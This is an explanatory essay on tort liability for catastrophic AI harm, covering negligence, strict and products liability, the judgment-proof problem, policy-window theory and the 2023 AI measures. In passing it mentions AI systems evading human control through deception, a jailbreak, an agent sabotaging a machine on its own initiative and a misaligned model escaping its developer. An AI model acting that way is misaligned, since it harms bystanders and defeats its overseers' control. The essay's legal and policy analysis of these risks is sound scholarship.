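# Liability for catastrophic AI harms and its absence from the policy measures of 2023

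## Tort liability, catastrophic harm and how ideas become policy

Liability for catastrophic AI harm is a legal duty on companies that build or deploy AI systems to pay for such harm when their systems cause it. Harm is catastrophic here if it is too large for the responsible firm and its insurers to cover in full. In 2023 governments issued or agreed orders, pledges, declarations, codes and laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, but almost none of these measures made developers pay for catastrophic harm. Detailed proposals for such liability began to appear in January 2024. One explanation for the gap is that legal scholars had not yet produced anything a government could enact. A competing explanation is that the idea did not suit the politics of the year. Judging between them requires tort law, economics and a theory of how governments adopt ideas.

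### What a claimant has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person (the claimant) can sue whoever caused the injury (the defendant) for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. Most American tort law is state law that judges developed case by case, though legislatures now amend it by statute. As Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, tort law therefore covers a new technology from the start, before anyone has passed a law about it.

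Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. If a driver looks at a phone instead of the road and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian must show that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough for a court to count, which usually means that the driver could have foreseen harm of this sort. Courts are also reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses such as lost revenue, which would matter after a cyberattack that emptied company accounts but physically hurt nobody.

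Products liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. Suppose the handle of a new kettle snaps and boiling water burns the owner. The owner must prove that the defendant sells kettles commercially and sold this one, that the kettle was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the burn, but need not show that anybody at the factory was careless. American courts began adopting this stricter rule in the 1960s, as the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) recounts, and from the 1980s many states passed statutes limiting what claimants can recover. One reason judges gave for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures.

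Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Weil's 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples: rubble from someone's dynamite hits a passer-by, and a neighbour's pet tiger bites off a hand. The victim must prove that the blast or the tiger caused the injury, and a good lock on the tiger's cage is no defence. Outside cases of defective products, courts apply this rule mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when people do them carefully.

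Of these rules, only negligence clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to Ramakrishnan. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, so it is unclear whether products liability covers a language model. It can also be unclear whom to sue, because one company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who wrote one of the January 2024 proposals, discussed that case in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The claimant might be able to sue all three companies. In many states, the claimant could collect the whole sum from any one that a court holds liable, and that company would then have to seek the others' shares from them.

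A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. Someone who negligently destroys $3,000 of property, for example, owes $3,000. Courts add punitive damages, to punish or deter, only for especially bad conduct.

### Compensation, deterrence and the people outside the deal

The two main purposes of liability are to compensate injured people and to deter harm, since those who expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, argues that compensation alone cannot justify the system, because ordinary insurance also compensates victims and does so far more cheaply. A number of estimates put the administrative costs of liability at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If lawsuits did nothing to prevent accidents, a society would do better to drop them and rely on insurance.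 The case for making AI developers liable therefore depends heavily on whether liability would change how they behave.

On this view, their behaviour needs changing because of externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. When a company sells an AI system to a customer, the price reflects what the system is worth to the two of them but not the risk to a third person. In the interview, Weil compares this to choosing between driving and walking to work. People weigh the time, money and exercise sensibly enough because they bear those themselves, but they ignore the risk of hitting a pedestrian unless they expect to pay for the injury. Liability corrects this well when the harm is concentrated. It works badly for exhaust fumes, because a vast number of people would each have a tiny claim, so a fuel tax is better in that case.

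In Shavell's model, *x* is what someone spends on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* is the harm if one happens. The socially best level of care minimizes the total *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the injurer pays both parts of that total and so chooses that level. Under negligence, the court requires the same level, and the injurer meets it exactly because doing so is cheaper than staying liable. In theory, then, the two rules produce equal care. The court needs more information under negligence, because it must work out the right level of care and observe the actual one, while under strict liability it need only measure the harm.

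The rules differ in how they affect the amount of a risky activity people undertake. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, and so has no financial reason to skip a pointless trip. Weil thinks AI developers would benefit in the same way, because a court would ask whether the firm ran the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have trained or released the model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also thinks a developer who argued that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour would mostly annoy the jury. The drug case only partly supports Ramakrishnan's position, because it concerns drugs that are bad for every patient, whereas a frontier model that caused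 a disaster would probably also have millions of satisfied users.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

Tort liability can compensate victims only if somebody is left to sue, a court can hear the case and the defendant can pay. Weil points out that human extinction would leave no claimants, that a lesser disaster might disrupt society so badly that courts stop functioning, and that the firm might run out of money, as it would if its system killed a million people. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so a million deaths would be a loss of about $10 trillion. Tort awards tend to be somewhat lower, but Weil understood existing insurance policies to top out at about $10 billion, a thousandth of that sum. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also argues that most of the expected harm from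 AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. Readers who think such scenarios very unlikely will reject that premise, but the payment problem arises even without it, whenever a plausible accident would cost more than the firm is worth.

Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way. Such people therefore engage in risky activities they should avoid, and take too little care when they do. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may build the plant only because it cannot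 lose more than its assets, and then spend too little on safety.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and that a court would hold the firm strictly liable.

- The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion.
- The firm can lose at most its $50 billion, so it expects to pay at most 1% of that, or $500 million.
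- A precaution that removes the risk costs $2 billion. Society would gain $10 billion for $2 billion. The firm would spend $2 billion to save $500 million, and it refuses.

The harm is 20 times the firm's worth, so the firm stops buying safety while another dollar would still prevent $20 of expected harm to other people. A worse catastrophe would not change its calculation. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that risks $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that risks $5 trillion at the same odds. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer release.

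Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because a defendant who takes due care escapes liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. The firm would still not take the $2 billion precaution under negligence, since the most it can expect to save is $500 million. Negligence can make a difference for cheaper precautions. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets that faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns below are calculated by multiplying those figures.

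| Safety regime | Cost | Risk that remains | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost plus the firm's expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

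The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the firm picks the basic one. If courts instead apply negligence and treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the firm upgrades, because its total cost is then $50 million rather than $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, the firm is better off spending $10 million and risking liability for negligence. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, but on these numbers the incentive to adopt the comprehensive one is too small to change the firm's choice. The model includes only money, whereas executives also care about their reputations and their own survival.

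Insolvency can also distort behaviour after an accident. A firm that has caused a ruinous loss and is waiting for the court's judgment has little left to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that it may gamble on further risky projects in the hope of earning enough to survive.

An alternative to liability is to regulate safety directly. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between them: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those parties could pay for the harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first consideration favours liability, because the companies have most of the expertise and officials would not need to know in advance which precautions work. The second favours regulation, because the possible harm exceeds the companies' assets. Shavell's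 1986 paper also lists ways to improve liability, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets for anyone who enters the activity, and liability for parent companies or others who control the injurer. Economists had therefore understood the general problem and a set of partial remedies for almost four decades when frontier AI arrived.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gave an influential account of what it takes for a known remedy to become law. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as one that government should deal with, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists draft and criticise proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. Governments adopt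 an idea when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this occasion a policy window, a short period in which governments are unusually willing to act. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress how fleeting it often is. Proposals usually have to exist before the window opens, because attention tends to move on before anyone can develop one from scratch.

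Scholars have since amended Kingdon's model, and *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews their criticisms. The model was meant to explain how issues reach the agenda, but many issues that reach it never lead to a policy. Nicole Herweg and colleagues therefore separated an agenda window, which produces a proposal, from a later decision window, in which party numbers and vetoes determine whether it is adopted. An idea that nobody proposed in 2023 failed at a different point from one that officials considered and dropped. Critics also say the model is loose enough to fit almost any outcome after the event. Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis responded with indicators that researchers can check. A proposal has better prospects if it is technically feasible, fits prevailing values and has an acceptable cost to the budget. The politics are favourable if voters associate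 the issue with the governing party, the national mood is supportive and organised opposition is limited.

Governments issued so many measures on advanced AI in 2023 that they had evidently recognised a problem, so the problem stream does not explain why liability was left out. The claim that the scholarship was not ready places the failure in the policy stream, while the claim that liability did not suit the politics places it in the politics stream. The two claims imply different outcomes after January 2024. If liability lacked only a proposal, it should have made headway once proposals existed and legislators took up AI again, whereas good drafting should have helped little if the obstacle was political. The two explanations are hard to separate, however, because scholars may put less work into ideas that they expect every legislature to reject, and in that case unfavourable politics would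 itself have kept the proposals from being written.

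## In what sense liability was absent from the 2023 measures

Both explanations assume that liability was absent in 2023. That could mean that officials never discussed it, that no legislator proposed it, or that no government adopted it. The right explanation depends on which is meant. If a proposal was pending before a legislature for two years and then failed, a lack of proposals cannot explain the absence.

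### What the measures contain

The main measures of 2023 are in seven texts. The earliest is the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or statement of planned policy, that ministers presented to Parliament in March. In July, President Biden secured promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The promises are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The same month, China's central government issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which are binding rules for AI services open to the public.

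On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). The same day, the G7 countries published a voluntary code for developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2023). Two days later in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). In December, EU negotiators settled the terms of the AI Act, which became law in 2024.

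The table gives the results of searching each text for liability, compensation, insurance and rights to sue. The entries for the AI Act are based on the version that became law.

| Measure | Legal force | Liability | Compensation for victims | Insurance | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper, March | Statement of policy | Discussed, decision deferred | Existing routes only | Only in examples of insurers that use AI | Nothing new |
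| White House commitments, July | Voluntary | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| China's interim measures, July | Binding | Providers answer for generated content as its producers | Nothing | Nothing | Users may complain to the authorities |
| Executive Order 14110, October | Binding on federal agencies, with reporting duties for some companies | Nothing | Nothing: the word refers only to pay for work | Unemployment insurance only | Expressly creates none |
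| G7 code, October | Voluntary | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | Political statement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, December | Binding | No new rule on paying victims | Existing rights continue | Compulsory only for bodies that certify AI systems | People may complain to a regulator |

The Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code of conduct address catastrophic harm but not liability for it. In the Declaration, governments recognised that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing, evaluation and other suitable measures. Under the G7 code, developers were to test for risks such as a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, reduce those risks and publish the results. The code contains nothing about who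 would pay for the damage.

Executive Order 14110 went further in defining dangerous models. Its category of "dual-use foundation models" included those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, or that could evade human control through deception. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report their safety-test results to the government and explain how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Section 13(c) said that the order created no legally enforceable rights. Executive orders routinely include such a clause, so it is poor evidence that officials considered and rejected liability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

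These omissions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because none of the measures was likely to create a new duty to pay for harm. The July promises, the G7 code and the Declaration had no legal force, and a president cannot rewrite state tort law by executive order. The White House described the July promises as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

EU legislators could have used the AI Act to make developers liable for harm, but they chose regulation instead. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A company that breaks these rules can be fined heavily, but the money goes to public funds, not to anyone harmed by the model. The Act's insurance requirement applies to the organisations that check whether high-risk systems meet the rules, not to developers.

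The EU was, however, dealing with compensation in separate legislation. In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed two liability directives, which each member state would carry out through its own laws. Legislators could therefore leave the subject out of the AI Act.

### What officials discussed

The UK white paper shows that liability was discussed in 2023. It included a section on who in the supply chain should be responsible for an AI system. One of its examples was a triage system that gives a patient bad medical advice, where unclear liability could make it hard for the patient to obtain redress. The government admitted that it did not know how tort law might fill gaps in consumer protection, and it asked the public whether existing routes to redress were adequate. It decided that it was "too soon to make decisions about liability" and that it would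 not create new rights or routes to redress for the time being.

Much of this discussion used "liability" to mean responsibility for complying with the government's five principles, which included safety and fairness. The government wanted to know which companies a regulator should pursue if those principles were breached. The discussion gave far less space to who should compensate injured third parties.

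It did say, though, that placing too much responsibility on businesses that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies adapt, would "hamper innovation", since third parties might use those models in many different settings. This is an argument against making developers liable, and ministers made it ten months before the detailed proposals of January 2024.

The white paper includes some ideas that those proposals could use. Ministers planned a central unit to monitor risks across the economy, including unlikely but extreme ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. The unit would also look at how other industries record near misses, which are incidents that did limited harm but could easily have ended in catastrophe. Ministers wanted to use such records to learn good practice, and did not suggest that companies should pay for near misses.

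Liability came up again at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the summaries of eight roundtables, which Britain published as host rather than as a statement of its own policy. Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center chaired the roundtable on the risks of integrating frontier AI into society. According to its summary, governments needed to clarify how existing rules should apply to privacy, liability and intellectual property, which would mean explaining the law rather than changing it.

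Schaake's roundtable dealt with crime, elections and inequality. The summaries of the sessions on biological weapons, sudden leaps in capability and the loss of human control over AI do not mention liability. Participants in the session on loss of control considered restricting AI development, or even pausing parts of it, with the support of "new incentives and levers". Liability could be one such lever, but the summary gives no examples.

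The scientists' roundtable concluded that the burden of proof on safety should remain with the companies selling AI. The participants were discussing tests that would demonstrate safety to policymakers, not a rule for lawsuits.

### What legislators proposed

In the United States, the most direct proposals came from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, the two senior members of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In June 2023 they introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, stops people from suing websites as the publishers of what their users post. The victim of a libel posted on a social network, for example, can sue the author but usually not the network. It was doubtful whether this protection covered a chatbot's answers, since the company's own system composes them, but the courts had not settled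 the point.

The bill would have allowed civil claims and criminal charges to proceed where the underlying conduct involved generative AI. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, and the bill went no further that year.

Even if it had passed, the bill would have removed a possible defence without creating a new claim. Suppose terrorists followed a chatbot's instructions and released a pathogen. The victims' families would no longer have to argue about Section 230, but they would still have to prove negligence or find some other ground for suing.

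Blumenthal and Hawley published a broader plan in September, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Victims would be able to sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms that courts recognise, and Congress would extend the law to new kinds of harm it did not already cover. In a framework about a page long, the senators did not specify whether victims would have to prove fault, or how a company would pay for a disaster whose damages exceeded its assets. Senators discussed liability again at a closed forum in November, but the framework did not become a bill in 2023.

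In September, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, a similar outline of future legislation on frontier AI. It included fault-based liability for developers who failed to take appropriate precautions. Wiener did not introduce a full bill until 2024.

European officials had much more detailed text in front of them. One of the Commission's two proposals of September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove a negligence claim involving AI. Suppose an AI system that controls a town's water supply adds the wrong dose of a chemical and poisons the residents. They suspect that the developer skipped a safety test the law required. Without help from the court, they might have to trace the error through a model whose workings even its developer does not fully understand. The directive would have given them two kinds of help:

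- **Disclosure:** The residents could ask a court to order the developer to hand over evidence about a high-risk system. If the developer refused, the court would presume that it had broken its duty of care.
- **Causation:** The residents would have to show that the developer broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and that the output poisoned them. The court would then presume that the breach caused the output, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

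The residents would still need to establish fault, either with evidence or through the presumption, so a careful developer would owe nothing even for a catastrophe.

The Commission had considered going further. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked it to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission postponed both ideas to a review, due five years after the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The Parliament's draft would have done almost nothing for the victims of a catastrophe, because it capped payments for death and injury at €2 million in total for all victims of a single operation of a system.

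In 2023 IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, contrasted the proposal with the British government's decision not to legislate on liability. But the proposed directive made little progress that year. The Parliament and the member states concentrated on finishing the AI Act, from which the directive borrowed basic terms such as "provider" and "high-risk AI system". Work resumed in 2024. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

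Some proposed legislation therefore did address AI liability. One bill was before the US Senate for half of 2023, and a complete directive was before the EU's legislators for the whole year. Neither would have imposed strict liability or compulsory insurance on frontier developers.

### The liability law that the EU agreed

The Commission's other proposal was a revised Product Liability Directive to replace the one from 1985. EU negotiators agreed on it on 14 December 2023, days after the deal on the AI Act, and the EU formally adopted it in October 2024. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and no court has yet applied it to an AI system.

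The revised directive defines software as a product in the EU, while in the United States it remains an open question whether software is one. The definition includes AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

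As in American products liability, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, how it might interact with other products, and the possible effects of its ability to keep learning after release. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

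Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes.

These limits would matter a great deal in a large accident. Suppose a defective AI system shuts down a country's electricity grid for a week in winter, with the following invented losses:

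| Loss | Amount | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 deaths, at €500,000 each | €1 billion | Yes |
| Burst pipes and other damage in private homes | €1 billion | Yes |
| Lost production and damaged equipment at businesses | €18 billion | No |
| **Total** | **€20 billion** | **€2 billion** |

The developer would owe a tenth of the total under the directive. Businesses could try to recover the rest under national law, but they would usually have to prove fault, and the law might restrict claims for purely financial loss.

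If a disaster mainly killed people, the directive would cover a much larger share. It also doesn't cap liability, whereas the 1985 directive let countries limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect to €70 million or more. A million deaths at the same €500,000 each would produce valid claims of €500 billion. But the directive does not require developers to carry insurance or hold minimum assets, so an uninsured developer worth €50 billion could pay only a tenth of the claims.

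Several kinds of catastrophe might not give rise to valid claims. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The company's own ignorance is not enough, because the test is what science as a whole could have discovered. Member states can also remove this defence for particular kinds of product under certain conditions. Still, it could protect a developer whose model behaved dangerously in a way that no existing test could have revealed, which is one of the main worries about frontier AI.

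The directive also does not cover harm that a model does before anyone has put it on the market or into service in the EU. It would probably not cover an accident during training at an American laboratory, even if the victims were European.

Deliberate misuse is harder to judge. A manufacturer is no less liable because someone else contributed to the damage, so a terrorist's involvement would not automatically excuse the developer. But the victims would have to convince a court that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot's safeguards to withstand a determined terrorist. A court might well agree if a simple trick had defeated the safeguards, but might not if experts had needed several months to defeat them.

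The revised directive is therefore an exception to the absence of liability in 2023, though only a partial one for catastrophic harm. It lets some victims of a catastrophe claim compensation without proving fault, but it does not solve the judgment-proof problem.

### Silence and immunity

A measure that does not address liability leaves existing rights to sue unchanged. Immunity takes those rights away, as Section 230 does for many claims against websites. Congress can also remove them through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Because most American tort law is state law, a federal AI statute could in principle have prevented injured people from suing developers at all.

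No measure of 2023 removed existing liability, and several confirmed that existing obligations continued. In Executive Order 14110, Biden wrote that using a new technology such as AI "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". The G7 code includes an instruction to comply with applicable legal frameworks. The preamble to the AI Act confirms that existing rights to compensation for defective products remain in force.

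The Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, are an especially clear example. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is safe from fines, but remains liable for any damage its experiment does to other people.

Later lawsuits confirmed that people could still bring ordinary liability claims against AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence and products liability. This early ruling did not decide whether the company was liable, but the company had no general immunity from suit.

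Regulations and voluntary promises can also influence what courts regard as reasonable care. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, because its service had generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission. The court relied partly on duties in China's interim measures, such as providing a way for people to complain, when it found that the company had not taken reasonable care. An American court could similarly treat the safety testing that companies promised in July 2023 as evidence of what a careful developer does. It would then be harder to win a lawsuit against a developer that had run the tests properly than against one that had skipped them.

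At the end of 2023, a frontier developer could therefore already be liable if its carelessness caused a catastrophe. It had no special protection, and it faced no liability beyond what general tort law imposed.

No government adopted a measure in 2023 designed to make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm. Officials discussed AI liability, legislators proposed rules for it, and the EU agreed to extend strict products liability to software. But none of the 2023 measures made developers liable for a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, or required them to hold insurance or assets to cover losses they could not otherwise pay.

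## Strict liability backed by compulsory insurance

Americans harmed by a frontier model would have to rely mainly on negligence law, as they would have at the end of 2023. RAND's 2024 primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains how such a case might go. The primer, whose main findings a legal blogger reprinted in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), concludes that developers already face considerable liability, particularly if they skip the safety practices of the leading companies. But the victims of a catastrophe might struggle to prove their case, which strict liability would make easier by removing the need to show negligence. A developer that lost might also be unable to pay, and compulsory insurance would help cover the damages.

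### What the victims would have to prove

Imagine criminals use a chatbot to write malware that shuts down a hospital network, and 40 patients die. Nobody can find the criminals, so the patients' families sue the chatbot's developer. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

Courts compare a defendant with the rest of its industry. According to the primer, if most developers take a precaution, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, courts will usually treat skipping it as strong evidence of negligence. In an essay for Noema, Weil imagines that OpenAI runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, and someone then jailbreaks it (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) to run an enormous internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

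Following industry custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most of the industry had not adopted them. The judges could say what the owners should have done, since radios were cheap and picked up weather forecasts. The families' lawyers may be unable to name a similar precaution because, as Weil told AXRP, even the leading companies do not really know how to build safe systems.

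Products liability raises a similar difficulty, even if the court accepts that a model is a product. Many states require a claimant who alleges a defective design to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. An engineer can do this for a kettle by sketching a stronger handle, but an expert on language models would have to show that a different design would have made the chatbot refuse the criminals but not legitimate programmers. Some states instead let a claimant show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. That test would help the parents of a child whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide more than it would help the families of the hospital patients.

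The families' claim is also harder to win because criminals carried out the attack. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable, but according to the primer, some require it to have been especially foreseeable. The families could argue that developers foresaw misuse, since they have discussed the risk at length and built safeguards against it, but the developer could respond that this kind of attack was new. Some judges may reject the claim even if the crime was foreseeable, and states already differ on this in gun cases. An attack with victims in 20 states could therefore lead to lawsuits under 20 sets of rules.

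The families must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that its chatbot did. If the developer skipped safety tests, the families must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model. Weil argues that claimants often won't be able to show this, because nobody can trace the cause of a model's behaviour through its inner workings.

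Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In 1962 a federal appeals court ordered a shipowner to pay full damages because the captain had not tried to rescue a sailor who fell overboard. By the time the crew noticed the sailor was missing, nobody had seen him for more than five hours, so he might already have drowned.

Claimants can sometimes prove carelessness without understanding the model. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could release a model one day before Google's. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If the allegation is true, a jury could find the decision careless without knowing how neural networks work.

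Ramakrishnan would go further and let juries infer negligence from sufficiently bad behaviour by the model, as they can when a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. This would help a factory worker injured when an AI agent sabotaged a machine on its own initiative, but it would do little for the hospital patients' families, because the chatbot that wrote the malware did what its users asked.

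### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove carelessness or show what better testing would have changed. They would still have to prove that the criminals needed the chatbot. Without new legislation, the most direct route to strict liability is for a court to decide that training or deploying a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, which is a question for the judge rather than the jury.

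Judges look for guidance to the Restatements, summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Second Restatement of Torts lists six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
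- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The Third Restatement requires only two things for strict liability: the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues that AI belongs in this category because its creators admit they do not know what it can do, for good or ill. Weil would include both training and deploying advanced systems, but the test gives different results for the two.

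Training is uncommon, since only a handful of companies train frontier models, but it is harder to show that training is highly dangerous. A model that nobody outside the company can use endangers the public only if someone steals it, it escapes, or the company uses it for work that affects outsiders. Ramakrishnan mentions a recent case in which a misaligned model, meaning one that pursued aims its developer did not intend, escaped from a frontier company and caused mischief elsewhere. Still, training does not have dynamite's long record of killing people, so a judge who applied the rule to training would have to rely largely on disputed predictions.

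Deployment exposes many more people to the risk, but it may count as common usage. An activity can be in common usage even if few companies carry it out. The Third Restatement gives the example of power lines, which only the utility operates but which run through every neighbourhood. Chatbots have become almost as familiar. A claimant could reply that the relevant activity is releasing a model with unprecedented abilities, which only a few companies do. Ramakrishnan expects highly dangerous abilities to spread to more developers soon, in the United States and abroad, so this reply may not work for long.

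Courts have also been unwilling to extend this kind of strict liability from people who use dangerous things to people who sell them. In 1985 Oregon's supreme court rejected such a claim against a gunmaker because the danger has to be inherent in the activity, not the result of improper use. Courts would probably reject the families' claim in the hospital case for the same reason. The families might argue that a developer is more involved than a gunmaker because it runs the chatbot on its own servers and can see how people use it. But if courts accepted that distinction, a developer could avoid strict liability by publishing the model's weights, after which it could neither monitor the model nor withdraw it. The gun cases are less relevant if a model does harm on its own initiative, since nobody has misused it.

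American attempts to make software developers generally liable by law have mostly failed, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Weil acknowledges that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would significantly extend existing law. The American Law Institute now has a project on civil liability for AI. Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University are the reporters who prepare its drafts, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Both have published objections to strict liability for AI, so the Institute seems unlikely to recommend it to judges. Legislatures can ignore the Institute's Restatements, and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill with a standard close to strict liability.

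### The benefits that developers do not keep

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause while receiving only part of the benefit. In an invented example, a medical chatbot earns its developer $100 million, is worth a further $1 billion to patients and hospitals, and causes $300 million in harm through plausible but mistaken diagnoses that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $800 million overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose $200 million and withdraw the chatbot. Under negligence the developer would not be liable for that harm, so it would keep its $100 million and continue to offer the chatbot.

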